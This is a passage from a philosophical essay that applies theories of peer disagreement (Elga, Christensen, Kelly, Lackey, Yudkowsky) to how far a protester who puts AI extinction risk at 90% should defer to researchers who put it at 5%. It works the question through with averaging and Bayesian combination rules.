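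In Elga's example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion and asks how likely Beth would be to get it right. But they have also discussed whether humans have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants and what role rights play in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong nearly every time. So Ann has reason to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and does not count her as a peer. If they disagreed about a multiplication problem instead, Ann could judge Beth's arithmetic without first taking a position on the answer.

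Disagreement about extinction from AI looks more like disagreement about abortion than about arithmetic, because the protester and a sceptical researcher probably also disagree about whether AI systems will have goals, whether people could switch them off and how soon they will surpass humans. Field's two clusters suggest that such opinions tend to go together. On Elga's argument, the protester could conclude that the researcher is wrong about most of what matters here and so is not her peer, and he could conclude the same about her.

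The obvious objection to Elga's view is that it excuses dogmatists. A conspiracy theorist also has a connected set of beliefs, and judged by those beliefs, every critic has been wrong about the surrounding facts. People who close off their thinking more thoroughly therefore have fewer peers whose disagreement they must take into account. The view can even require someone to become more confident when a person she considers reliably mistaken disagrees with her.

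Elga considers a version of this complaint, that on his view people should listen only to those who already agree with them. He answers that everyone should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that the only issue is how much weight the disagreement itself should carry. He adds that people on the same side sometimes disagree too. A friend who differs from someone a little on related questions may still be almost as likely as they are to be right, and on Elga's view people should then give way far more than most of them do.

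A second objection is harder for Elga to answer. Beth also disputes Ann's opinions about souls and rights, so perhaps Ann should treat the whole cluster as one large question and set all of it aside. Elga replies that Ann would then have no definite opinion of how good a judge Beth is. She might know that Beth is good at mathematics, but they could also disagree about whether that helps with ethics. Elga's view would then not determine what Ann should believe, so it would not require her to suspend judgement.

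That reply means Ann doesn't have to give way, but it doesn't justify calling Beth an inferior. If nothing remains by which to compare them, Ann can't tell whether Beth is her inferior, peer or superior, and the encyclopedia and Croce both recommend treating such people much like peers. A protester who gives this reply to sceptical researchers would lose her grounds for ranking them below herself.

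Elga also limits his argument to disagreements so deep that no common ground remains. If Ann and Beth share much of their outlook and differ only on abortion and a few related issues, Ann may well have to count Beth as a peer or nearly one. Elga thinks few disagreements on hotly disputed matters are this shallow, but the dispute about AI seems to be for many people. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. In the 2023 collaboration, sceptics and concerned participants had similar expectations of AI's mental abilities by 2100.

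The protester therefore cannot dismiss the sceptics as wrong about everything to do with AI, because she probably agrees with them about much of it. She could argue that they give too little weight to long theoretical arguments, but to count that as a defect in their judgement, she would need evidence other than their low estimate of extinction risk.

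## The conciliatory view and how far it would move a protester

Suppose the protester accepts that a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% is her peer on that question. On the conciliatory view, she must move her credence substantially towards his once she learns that they disagree. Philosophers who defend this view usually start from small everyday disagreements, where most people share their intuitions, and argue that larger ones work the same way.

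### The restaurant bill

The best-known example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill evenly. Two of them do the sum in their heads. One becomes confident that each person owes $43, and the other that each owes $45. The two have done this many times, and when their answers have differed, each has been right equally often. Neither is more tired or more sure than usual, and neither has drunk more wine than usual. Christensen concludes that the first friend should lose confidence in $43 and treat the two answers as about equally likely. According to Vavova's *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014), nearly everyone in the debate agrees that people should lose confidence in cases like this, but they disagree about why.

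Christensen's explanation comes down to five steps:

1. The first friend has good reason to think that the second is as reliable as he is at this kind of sum.
2. Their answers differ, so at least one of them has made a mistake.
3. In judging who made it, he must not rely on his own calculation, because the disagreement calls that calculation into question. Philosophers call this rule the Independence principle.
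4. Once he sets the calculation aside, a mistake of his own explains the disagreement as well as a mistake of hers.
5. He should therefore move his credence towards hers, and if the two explanations are equally good, he should go about halfway.

The protester can follow her own argument, and it may seem to her to work, but Christensen's example of two weather forecasters suggests that this doesn't put her in a better position than the diner. The forecasters have the same training, data and track record, yet one arrives at a 55% chance of rain and the other at 45%. If asked the day before who would be more likely to have gone wrong in such a case, each would have called it a toss-up. Each also knew then that they would find their own reasoning convincing, so finding it convincing now gives neither of them a new reason to think the other made the mistake.

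When people disagree about credences, it is less obvious that somebody has made a mistake, because the evidence about AI may allow more than one reasonable estimate. Christensen doubts that evidence allows this. He describes two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis because one cares more about simplicity and the other about fit with the data. One is 65% confident in the diagnosis and the other 35%. If both credences were reasonable and the diagnosis called for an excruciating treatment, the more confident doctor would have to tell his colleague that her opinion has just as much support as his, and recommend the treatment anyway. Christensen adds that even if the evidence allows a range of reasonable credences, two opinions can be too far apart to both fall within it. A gap of 85 percentage points looks too wide.

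*Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity*, a later paper by Christensen, shows that the argument also works without any claim about who is being reasonable. A person can adjust her opinion after reading a thermometer because she thinks it is accurate, without thinking that it is rational. So for the argument to apply to the protester, she only needs to think that the researcher's estimate is as likely to be accurate as her own.

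### What the Independence principle rules out

Vavova points out that without the Independence principle, the diner could admit that his friend is just as good at sums and still say that the answer is $43, so she must have slipped this time. A protester would be making the same argument if she said that AI is going to kill everyone, so anyone who answers 5% has misjudged the evidence. Someone who reasons like this could dismiss any number of experts on any subject.

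The principle does allow people to dismiss some disagreements. If the friend had said that each person owed $450, more than the whole bill, the diner could have ignored her. Christensen explains that checking an answer against common sense is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not done it. But strong confidence alone does not justify dismissing a disagreement. Suppose a man adds up the numbers on his friend's lottery ticket, one of a million, and finds that she has lost. He can be extremely confident of that. If she then adds them up and says she has won, and he is sure she isn't joking, his confidence should fall a long way, because she used the same method and he has no reason to think he used it better.

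Being very sure doesn't entitle the protester to discount the researcher's view. She needs evidence that her way of reasoning is more reliable than his, and a long theoretical argument about future technology is much more fallible than the simple check that one diner's share can't exceed the whole restaurant bill.

Critics say the principle sometimes forces people to ignore good evidence. Justin, in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, discusses an example in which Rory has just read an article about the fourteenth-century plague, and her colleague Max, who knows as much common history as she does, says the plague never happened. It would be absurd for Rory to start doubting the Black Death. Justin replies that the principle sets aside only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in doubt, here their common historical knowledge. Rory can still rely on the article, because Max has not read it.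 Justin concedes that it is not always clear what belongs to the shared background, and that the case gets harder if Max has read the article too.

On this reading, the protester can appeal to safety research that a researcher has never seen, but not to her own weighing of arguments they both know. This helps her against the respondents in Field's survey who had barely heard of instrumental convergence, but not much against the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, who knew the arguments well.

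The protester has never met the people who answered the surveys, which would matter if the duty to conciliate came from a relationship. The philosopher Fabienne Peter has proposed that people who deliberate together should give ground because they are accountable to one another. Chaturvedi and Kashyap reject this in *Conciliation without Command*. They argue that a peer's disagreement matters because it is evidence that one may have made a mistake, and that an absent peer can supply such evidence too. If they are right, a thousand anonymous survey answers can give the protester reason to revise her estimate.

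### The equal weight view

Elga's *equal weight view* is a more exact version of the conciliatory view. When someone finds that an adviser disagrees with her, she should consider herself as likely to be right as she would have predicted for such a disagreement before she thought the question through. With a peer, that probability is 50%. It also depends on the circumstances, so if she knows that her adviser can't think straight in hot weather and the day is hot, she can favour her own answer.

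Elga argues for this in *Reflection and Disagreement* by considering what would follow if people could favour their own judgement. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a long series of them without learning the results, and whenever they disagree, the first friend may be 70% confident that she is right. After 100 disagreements, she should expect to have been right in about 70 and be more than 99.9% confident that she has the better record. She would have concluded that she is the better judge just by comparing her answers with her friend's and assuming that most of her own were correct. Elga calls this absurd, even if the first friend really has judged the races better.

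In the horse race, "who is right?" has a clear meaning because one horse wins. What equal weight requires is less clear when one person says 90% and the other 5%. Elga says that the view does not in general call for averaging the two numbers, though people often assume it does. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) take the essential point to be that the result should depend only on the credences and not on whose they are. Several rules satisfy this, and they would move the protester by quite different amounts.

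### Three ways to combine 90% and 5%

*Simple averaging* adds the two credences and divides by two:

(0.90 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.475

The protester ends up at 47.5%. This makes sense if she thinks there is a 50% chance that her own credence is the right response to the evidence and a 50% chance that the researcher's is.

*Averaging log-odds* uses the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. Her odds of extinction are 9 to 1, or 9, and his are 1 to 19, or about 0.053. Their natural logarithms are 2.20 and −2.94, which average to −0.37. Converting back gives odds of 0.69, a probability of about 41%. The result is below the simple average because his odds of 19 to 1 against are further from even than her odds of 9 to 1 in favour.

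The *multiplicative rule* of Easwaran and colleagues treats the researcher's answer as a piece of evidence. The protester multiplies her odds, just as Goldman's novice did on hearing from an expert. Suppose she thinks that the chance of a peer reporting a credence of q is proportional to q if extinction is coming and to 1 − q if it isn't. A report of 5% is then 19 times likelier if humanity survives, so her odds fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 19. With p for her credence, the rule is:

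pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)) = 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 0.32

| Rule | One peer at 5% | Nine peers at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 47.5% | 13.5% |
| Averaging log-odds | 41% | 8% |
| Multiplicative rule | 32% | about 1 in 36 billion |

All three take a protester who thought extinction very likely to a credence below 50% after she has heard from a single peer.

Simple averaging is the easiest rule to use but has some odd consequences. If the protester meets the nine researchers one at a time and averages her current estimate with each of theirs, she ends at about 5.2%, compared with 13.5% if she hears all nine at once. Averaging also never counts agreement as support. In another of Christensen's examples, which Easwaran and colleagues discuss, a doctor is 97% confident in a dosage and learns that an equally good colleague, working independently, is 96% confident in the same one.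 Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident. The multiplicative rule would raise both doctors to about 99.9%, which seems closer to the truth.

Averaging log-odds is very sensitive to extreme answers. If the researcher had said one in a million instead of 5%, the simple average would be 45%, but averaging log-odds would move the protester to 0.3%. A single peer who answered exactly zero would move her to zero. At least one in twenty of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave that answer, so anyone averaging their log-odds must first decide how to treat the zeros.

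### Shared evidence and separate evidence

The multiplicative rule suits people who have looked at different evidence, because it counts any evidence they share twice. For opinions about objective chances, it effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own, a result that *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) credits to a 2010 paper by Dietrich. The 2024 paper itself shows that laypeople can sometimes use the rule to resolve disagreements between experts.

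It also treats 50% as neutral, so any estimate below 50% counts as evidence against extinction. That is a strange starting point for estimating the chance of human extinction. Easwaran and colleagues show how to change the neutral point with an example of friends planning a beach day in Southern California, who all know that it is sunny there 80% of the time. If one of them says the chance of sun on Saturday is 80%, she has told the others nothing new, so they should treat 80% as neutral.

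This change makes a large difference to the protester. Suppose she and the researcher both started at 10%, before looking at any specific evidence about AI. His 5% is then only mild evidence against extinction, and she should move from 90% to 81%. If they both started at 5%, his estimate gives her no new evidence, and she should stay at 90%. If they both started at 1%, what he has learned since has made him more worried, and she should raise her estimate to about 98%.

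The same rule and the same two credences can give anything from 32% to 98%, depending on the starting point, about which the two people may disagree. Different starting points also divided the sceptics and the worried participants in the 2023 collaboration.

The two kinds of averaging fit the protester's situation better, because she and the researcher have mostly drawn on the same public arguments and experiments. He also has technical experience that she lacks, which is a reason for her to move somewhat closer to his estimate than averaging would take her. But if she has evidence that he lacks, that is a reason to move less.

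### How many experts are in a survey?

If the protester is one of ten equals and the other nine say 5%, simple averaging takes her to 13.5%:

(0.90 + 9 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.135

Averaging the log-odds gives −2.43, which is about 8%. Her own careful reasoning counts for a tenth of the result, and with 99 peers it would count for a hundredth. Some critics find this hard to accept. Elga replies that people should do exactly this in arithmetic. If 99 equally competent people independently got a different answer to a sum, anyone sensible would believe them. Christensen similarly imagines an ordinary diner who keeps full confidence in $43 after 17 expert calculators have all arrived at $45. He would be grossly irrational, even if $43 were correct.

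The word "independently" matters because ignoring it leads to results like the multiplicative rule's one in 36 billion chance of extinction. Nobody should be that sure of humanity's survival just because nine people thought there was a 5% chance of disaster. The rule gives this figure because it assumes that each of the nine has separate evidence, and that each answer of 5% is evidence against extinction.

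Easwaran and colleagues give a smaller example of the same mistake. Three peers have credences of 80%, 60% and 60%. If the first learns the other two's original opinions, the multiplicative rule takes her to 90%. But if those two have already talked and raised their credences to 69%, and she then counts both new opinions, she ends up at 95% because she has counted each of their original opinions twice. Researchers who work in the same laboratories, read the same papers and argue with one another are much like the two peers who talked.

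If all nine researchers just took their opinion from their old supervisor, the protester should count them as one person, and simple averaging brings her back to 47.5%. If they belong to three schools of thought that formed their opinions independently, she should count them as three people, which gives about 26%.

Statisticians have a standard formula for the effect of correlated errors. If n people are equally accurate and any two of their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With 1,321 respondents, as in the 2023 survey, and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to about ten, the number of equals in the example. Nobody knows the real correlation for extinction estimates, but even a weak one would make the survey worth far fewer than 1,321 independent answers.

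The median of 5% also doesn't represent everyone in the survey well. Simple averaging uses the mean, which was 16.2% because a worried minority gave much higher estimates. If the protester averaged her 90% with all 1,321 answers, she would end up at about 16%, more than three times the figure people usually quote. A conciliatory protester therefore has no particular reason to aim for the median.

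### When the researcher is the better judge

The protester should move further still if she thinks the researcher is a better judge of the question than she is. Christensen uses disagreement with a superior to support meeting peers halfway. Suppose a doctor is 65% confident in one of two diagnoses, and a colleague with slightly better judgement is 65% confident in the other. The doctor should base the treatment on the colleague's diagnosis, and most people would want him to if they were the patient. He should therefore go more than halfway towards a slightly better colleague, so it would be odd to stop well short of halfway with an equally good one.

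If the protester gives the researcher's estimate twice the weight of her own, she moves to 33% by simple averaging or to about 23% by averaging log-odds. If she defers to him completely, she adopts his 5%. Elga thinks people should rarely defer completely, because almost any adviser could say something so strange that it would be better to conclude the adviser has gone mad than to believe it.

Even complete trust in someone's judgement doesn't always mean copying her answer. In Elga's example, a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, but doesn't know that a listener has been seeding the clouds. The listener should ask what she would think if she knew. The protester can likewise ask what a researcher who has never read any safety research would say after reading it. The 2023 collaboration suggests that the researcher's answer might not change much, since the sceptics there barely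 changed their estimates.

Among people concerned with AI risk, the best-known defence of this sort of deference is probably Gregory Lewis's 2017 essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*. Lewis recommends that people treat their own opinion as just one among those of their peers and give more weight to experts. He also distinguishes between what someone's own reading of the arguments suggests and what she should believe all things considered. The protester could say that her own reading suggests a 90% chance of extinction, but that her actual credence is much lower because so many capable people disagree.

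### Does the view undermine itself?

Many able philosophers reject the conciliatory view. Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, so its supporters have to apply it to their own disagreement with the critics. Jackson (2021), in *Dilemmas, Disagreement, and Dualism*, describes the result as a widely acknowledged problem: if the view is true, it seems nobody can rationally believe it.

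Christensen accepts part of this. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he said that he is significantly less confident in the conciliatory view than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it. He added, as a joke, that he is probably still a bit more confident than the view allows.

The conciliatory view can be true even if people ought to doubt it, and doubting it doesn't take the protester all the way back to 90%. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she should average her estimate with the researcher's, which gives 47.5%, and that she should keep her 90%. Splitting the difference gives about 69%. A determined opponent would object that splitting the difference is itself conciliatory. But to get back to 90%, the protester would have to be almost certain that the conciliatory view is wrong, and many good philosophers disagree with her about that too.

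Some recent critics have gone further. Justin reports that Lord has written an "obituary" for the view and that Dixon says there is "no hope" for it. Justin defends the view, only as a working hypothesis, by separating what it says about peers from a more general claim, that evidence about one's own reliability should affect what one believes about the question itself. Justin concedes that the general claim is still in dispute, but if it is true, the conciliatory view probably follows. Critics who reject the view may therefore also have to reject the general claim, and then explain why a doctor who learns that she has taken a drug that impairs judgement should have someone check her prescriptions.

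### Would it leave people without convictions?

People disagree about nearly every question in politics, ethics and religion. If they have to meet their peers halfway each time, they may end up with no firm opinions on anything that matters. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness, and Jackson cites the philosopher James Fritz, who has written about "moral spinelessness", among those who raise this objection. A movement would not last long if its members gave up their cause whenever they met an intelligent opponent.

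Vavova answers a moral version of this worry, that the conciliatory view would leave people agnostic about most of morality. Hardly anyone disagrees that pain is bad or that parents should look after their children. We would have no basis for counting someone who did as a peer on moral questions, since he would be wrong about nearly everything we could use to judge him. Peers do disagree about harder questions, such as whether the death penalty is ever justified, but the evidence on these is often poor and bias is common, so Vavova thinks some agnosticism is reasonable. How far a person should move also depends on how good her reasons are for counting the other as a peer. If the protester has only a vague idea of the researcher's abilities and gives his estimate a fifth of the weight, the weighted average leaves her at 73%.

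This reply works well for the protester's values. She and the researcher almost certainly agree that the death of everyone would be a catastrophe, so the conciliatory view gives her no reason to revise that conviction. The reply does much less to protect her 90% estimate, which is a forecast about a technology that nobody has built yet. Christensen says that disagreement is widespread where evidence is scarce and people are bad at judging it, and extinction from AI is a clear example. Christensen also allows that research may go better when people are overconfident in their own theories, but says that this does not make their confidence rational. A protest movement could likewise benefit from its members' overconfidence without that making their confidence rational.

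Jackson proposes a compromise in which people lower their credences but keep their beliefs. Jackson treats belief and credence as separate states of mind, neither of which reduces to the other. To believe something is to take a stand on it, while a credence reflects how strong the evidence is. A protester who has dropped from 90% to 70% might therefore still believe that AI will kill everyone. It is much harder to see how she could believe it at 41%, since she would then think it probably won't happen.

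### Does it throw away the evidence?

The most serious complaint is that people who conciliate give too little weight to the evidence about the question itself. *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity* gives an example in which two friends with equally good records work on a logic problem. One correctly sees that a conclusion follows from three claims they both accept, and the other denies that it follows. On the conciliatory view, the first friend should end up unsure of the conclusion, although he is confident of three claims that guarantee it. Christensen presents this as a consequence of his own view and agrees that the friend violates an ideal of rationality. He calls such cases "rational toxicity" because the best response to all of the evidence breaks a rule that a perfect reasoner would follow.

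His defence is that people are not perfect reasoners and can't tell from their own reasoning when they have made a mistake. The friend's disagreement is extra evidence of a mistake. Like any evidence, it can mislead, so someone who follows it will sometimes give up a correct answer.

Justin illustrates this with a case borrowed from other philosophers. A pilot correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and her instrument readings strongly support this. Her co-pilot then points out that at their altitude they may be short of oxygen, which impairs reasoning without the pilot noticing, and that pilots in this condition get such calculations right only half the time. She would be reckless to ignore him just because the numbers look right to her. Yet if she becomes less confident, she too is giving her instrument readings less weight than they deserve. So the complaint applies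 whenever people take evidence of their own unreliability seriously.

The complaint is also weaker against the protester than against the logician. She has no proof to abandon, because nothing that she and the researcher both accept guarantees that AI will cause extinction. Conciliating also doesn't stop her from responding to new evidence. Suppose she has averaged log-odds with the researcher and her estimate is now 41%. A laboratory then publishes a result three times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Her odds should triple, raising her estimate to about 67%.

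Under the conciliatory view, she may no longer give her own reading of the old arguments more weight than his. If her reading was better, conciliating has made her less accurate, and Thomas Kelly, a prominent critic of the view, has argued that in such a case she need not have moved so far.

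## Steadfast views and what they allow a protester to believe

On a steadfast view, a person may sometimes leave her credence unchanged, or nearly unchanged, after learning that a peer disagrees. Philosophers who hold such views disagree about when she may do this, and some think it depends on things she can't easily check.

### Whoever read the evidence correctly

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that a peer's disagreement gives someone who has examined the evidence thoroughly no reason to change her mind. The usual argument for changing it is that the two peers are in symmetrical positions. Kelly replies that equals don't always perform equally well, just as two chess players of equal skill don't draw every game. If one peer has judged this particular evidence well and the other badly, the first may keep her view and the second should change his.

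He also suspects that people who give weight to a peer's opinion count the same evidence twice. An insurance company charges teenagers more because, as a group, they drive recklessly. If it could observe exactly how one teenager drives, it would learn nothing more from her age. The researcher's 5% likewise reflects his judgment of the arguments about AI, which the protester has already read.

Kelly adds that the number of people on each side can be accidental. If a tyrant locked up every AI researcher who answered below 10%, the survey median would rise, but the strength of the arguments would not change.

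On this view, the protester may keep her 90% estimate if the available evidence supports about 90%. If the evidence supports 5%, she was already wrong before she heard of any survey, however sincere she is and however many years she has spent reading. Whoever has read the evidence correctly may keep their estimate, but she and the researcher each think they have.

In *Persistent disagreement*, Elgin shows how awkward this is with two palaeontologists, Jack and Jill, who disagree about whether the Neanderthals died out or evolved into later humans. Each must conclude that the other has reasoned badly, though neither can find the mistake. Nobody can tell which of them is rational without first settling what happened to the Neanderthals, so neither can use a belief's rationality as a reason to think it true. And if Jack can dismiss Jill this easily, her disagreement gives him no reason to check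 his own work.

The view is also harder to accept for credences than for plain beliefs. It may seem tolerable for someone to keep believing a claim that a peer doesn't believe, but according to *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, it is extremely implausible that she needn't change her credence at all.

### Counting both the evidence and the disagreement

Kelly later agreed that the disagreement itself counts as evidence. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) imagines a mathematician who proves a conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time. Each independently calls it unsound. The proof is correct, but she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain of it. And if the verdict of the whole profession should lower her confidence, the first colleague's verdict should already have lowered it a little, because if no single verdict made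 a difference, she could hear them all one by one and stay just as confident.

Kelly's revised position, the Total Evidence View, gives weight to two kinds of evidence. First-order evidence is about the question itself, such as arguments and experiments about AI. Higher-order evidence, such as a peer's disagreement, is about how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. He thinks neither kind always outweighs the other.

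He objects to averaging because it ignores the first-order evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 30% in some claim, but two people both misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. They meet and average their credences to 80%. If averaging were all that rationality required, their new opinion would be reasonable just because they had averaged. Two protesters could do the same after a meeting, but their agreement wouldn't correct a mistake they had both made.

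Kelly gives no formula for combining the two kinds of evidence, but a crude one shows how the view works. It gives two thirds of the weight to the first-order evidence and one third to the average of the protester's and the researcher's opinions, 47.5%. If the arguments and experiments support 90%, she should end up at about 76%. If they support only 10%, she should end up at 22.5%, far below the 47.5% she would reach by simple averaging. The Total Evidence View can therefore require a protester to lower her estimate further than the conciliatory view does.

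As the number of peers grows, their combined opinions count for more, until those opinions swamp the first-order evidence. Like Goldman, Kelly discounts opinions that people have picked up from one another. The more that AI researchers' opinions come from other researchers, the more the protester's own reading of the arguments matters, whether or not that reading is sound.

She can't judge whether that reading is right by how sure she feels, because, as Kelly points out, bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning. Like Goldman's novice, she can watch how the other side argues. In another of Kelly's examples, a seminar member starts out regarding a classmate as a peer, then spends a semester hearing him give answers to objections that seem weak to her. She may reasonably stop regarding him as a peer, provided his answers really were weak and she wasn't too dogmatic to see their merits.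 A protester who has listened to sceptics for years may have heard weak answers or may have been too dogmatic to recognise good ones, and Kelly admits that the two can look the same from the inside. On this view, she can reasonably keep an estimate near 90% only if the first-order evidence is very strong and the opposing opinions are few or mostly copied from one another.

### Insight that nobody can put into words

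Perhaps the protester has evidence that she can't share. Van Inwagen, in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, describes disagreeing about free will and other questions with David Lewis, a philosopher of "truly formidable intelligence". Lewis understood every argument van Inwagen could offer and still rejected his conclusions. Van Inwagen's best guess is that he has some insight that he doesn't know how to communicate and that Lewis lacks.

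He adds that this guess may be wrong. He is confident only that people can somehow be justified in holding philosophical opinions that equally able people reject, since otherwise they would be justified in holding hardly any. He says the same about politics. Learned people disagree about whether capital punishment deters crime, and few who know this give up their political opinions.

A person may have an insight they can't explain. An experienced nurse, for example, may sense that a patient is about to get worse before she can say why. A hospital can count how often she is right, but nobody can do that for hunches about extinction.

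After ten years of building AI systems, the researcher may also have a feeling for their limits that he can't fully explain to an outsider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this symmetry with Richard Feldman's example of two people with equally good eyesight who look out at the same university lawn. One sees the dean and the other sees nobody. Neither can share the visual experience with the other, yet Feldman thinks both should become much less confident. Elgin, who also disagreed with Lewis, thinks it "exceedingly unlikely" that she had an insight Lewis lacked.

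To keep her 90% this way, the protester would need an independent reason to trust her insight over the researcher's. The most obvious one would be a record of successful predictions about AI. Even a good record would only weakly support her extinction estimate, though, because accuracy in the Persuasion Tournament had so little to do with how much risk people saw.

She might say that she can't believe 41%, whatever the arithmetic requires. Elgin takes this kind of reply seriously, because people don't choose their beliefs and can't have a duty to do the impossible. But they do have some control over what influences them, so Elgin thinks they should ask whether to put themselves in a position to be moved by disagreement. A protester who discusses AI only with other protesters makes it less likely that a good objection will move her.

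### Trusting one's own point of view

Other philosophers argue that people are entitled to some special trust in themselves. In *The moral evil demons*, Wedgwood (2010) points out that a person's own intuitions can guide her reasoning directly, while other people's beliefs cannot. He thinks this justifies a basic trust in her own perspective that she needn't extend to those who disagree with her, though he accepts that disagreement may still give her reason to be less confident.

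David Enoch, another defender of self-trust, denies that people can treat themselves as just one more measuring instrument. The protester has to judge the researcher's reliability by his record as she sees it, and in her view he has just made a mistake about extinction. She may therefore trust his judgement a little less. If she thought he had been right about 80 of the last 100 questions they discussed, his record is now 80 out of 101, or about 79%, so one disagreement gives her very little reason to discount him.

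The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies to arguments from self-trust. First, the protester also believes that the researcher is her peer and that he disagrees with her, so trusting herself includes taking those beliefs seriously. Second, if self-trust were enough to justify standing firm against a peer, it would seem to let a beginner stand firm against an expert too. *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* argues that because people trust their own moral intuitions without evidence that these are reliable, they must trust other people's in the same way.

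Self-trust could justify keeping the 90% estimate only if it outweighed everything the protester knows about the researcher's competence, and Wedgwood doesn't argue that it does. His argument also concerns moral beliefs that rest on intuition, whereas an extinction estimate depends on many claims about technology and politics. His argument better supports her conviction that companies have no right to gamble with other people's lives.

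### How strong was the case beforehand?

Lackey (2010) argues in *What should we do when we disagree?* that the right response to a disagreement depends on how well justified the belief was beforehand. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she is counting the colleagues who will attend a conference. Two are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, which makes four, but her colleague Harry says that two and two don't make four. She needn't become any less sure of the sum, because something has gone badly wrong with one of them, and she knows much more about her own sobriety, sincerity and attention than about Harry's.

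The friends dividing a restaurant bill start with much less justification, so each should become less confident. Lackey's view can also explain why the number of dissenters matters. A rigid steadfast view can't explain why a person should eventually defer to a large number of independent peers, while a rigid conciliatory view has her give too much weight to a single dissenter even when many other peers share her belief.

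The protester would need a case for 90% that was nearly as secure as simple arithmetic. Suppose the argument for extinction has four steps: AI far surpasses humans, it develops dangerous goals, it is able to kill everyone, and society fails to stop it. For the combined probability to be 90%, the steps must average about 97% each, given the steps before them. If there are several separate routes to extinction, each can be less likely. With two independent routes, each needs a probability of only about 68%, but that is still high for an event without precedent.

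A protester's knowledge of her own state of mind doesn't help her much either. In Lackey's example, such knowledge gives Lackey good reason to suspect that Harry, rather than she, is drunk or joking. But it can't explain why the well-informed sceptics in the 2023 collaboration still disagreed.

Lackey also allows one well-justified belief to protect another that is less secure. If the protester has excellent evidence that a particular researcher has never thought about extinction, she can largely ignore his survey answer, but she can't say the same of everyone who responded. Her 90% estimate has much weaker support than narrower claims, such as the claim that nobody can yet guarantee control over an AI far more capable than humans. On Lackey's view, she could hold those narrower claims more firmly.

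### Can 90% and 5% both be reasonable?

Permissivism is the claim that one body of evidence can allow several rational credences. The opposing uniqueness thesis is that it allows only one. Douven (2009) describes how some philosophers argue from uniqueness to conciliation. If only one response to the evidence is rational, two peers who disagree can't both be responding rationally. Each has as much reason to suspect herself as the other, so neither can rationally keep her belief. If permissivism is true, this argument fails because uniqueness is false.

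Kelly rejects uniqueness. He describes two people with the same evidence, one with a credence of 70% and the other slightly lower. Each regards the other's credence as perfectly reasonable, and Kelly sees no reason for either to change their own. Uniqueness also implies exactly one rational set of starting probabilities, which he says is too strict even for most hardliners on the subject.

People who update correctly on the same evidence can still end up very far apart if they started with different probabilities. Suppose that all the evidence about AI is nine times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. A protester who started at 50% should now be at 90%. A researcher who started at about 0.6% should be at 5%, and a sceptic who started at about 1 in 9,000 should be at 0.1%.

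The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under certain conditions, people who update correctly and know one another's opinions can't go on disagreeing. Kelly points out that the proof assumes they began with the same probabilities. The two sides in the 2023 collaboration evidently began with different ones.

The protester can use permissivism to defend her 90% only if rational estimates can differ by 85 percentage points. Kelly's example requires only a slight difference, and a permissivist may well say that some starting points are unreasonable. But if a starting point of 50% is permitted, it is hard to see why one of 1 in 9,000 should not be, since both are guesses about something that has never happened. She could then keep her estimate, but she would have to concede that a sceptic at 0.1% may be just as rational. Her estimate could also be rational but inaccurate. If she thinks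 the researcher's number is as likely to be accurate as hers, she still has Christensen's reason to move towards it.

### Yudkowsky against modesty

These philosophers were not writing about AI, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has written about both AI risk and when to trust one's own judgement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In his earlier book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he argues against what he calls modest epistemology, roughly the view that people should almost never trust their own reasoning over the judgement of experts or people in general.

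Yudkowsky thinks that whether an amateur can outdo the experts depends on the incentives in their field. An amateur shouldn't expect to spot a mispriced share in a large company, because professionals who noticed the error would already have made money by correcting it. But the Bank of Japan's governors didn't get rich by choosing a better policy, and outsiders who saw a mistake couldn't profit by fixing it. Yudkowsky had sided with economists who thought the bank was creating too little money. When it changed course in 2013 and the economy grew faster, he took this as confirmation.

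He describes several ways a whole field can keep making a mistake. The people who decide may not benefit from deciding well, those who know better may be unable to convince those who could act, or everyone may be stuck with an arrangement that nobody can abandon on their own. He also thinks much of modesty's appeal is social, because people fear failing or claiming more status than others will grant them. He still tells readers to test their opinions with bets and experiments and to admit mistakes quickly, and he doesn't recommend constant rebellion.

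By this standard, the researchers' 5% estimate deserves much less trust than a share price. No one earns a bonus for an accurate extinction estimate, and nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

This shows that the field could be badly wrong, but not that its estimate is too low or that the protester's is better. Her movement has poor incentives too, since a member who lowers her estimate to 5% wins no prize and may lose friends. The Persuasion Tournament at least offered prizes, and its participants gave low estimates.

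Almost every field has some bad incentives that a crank can cite to explain why its experts are wrong. A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that cranks ignore advice to be modest anyway, so the advice mainly holds back competent people. That is a fair point about the effects of the advice, but it doesn't help the protester work out whether she is competent or a crank.

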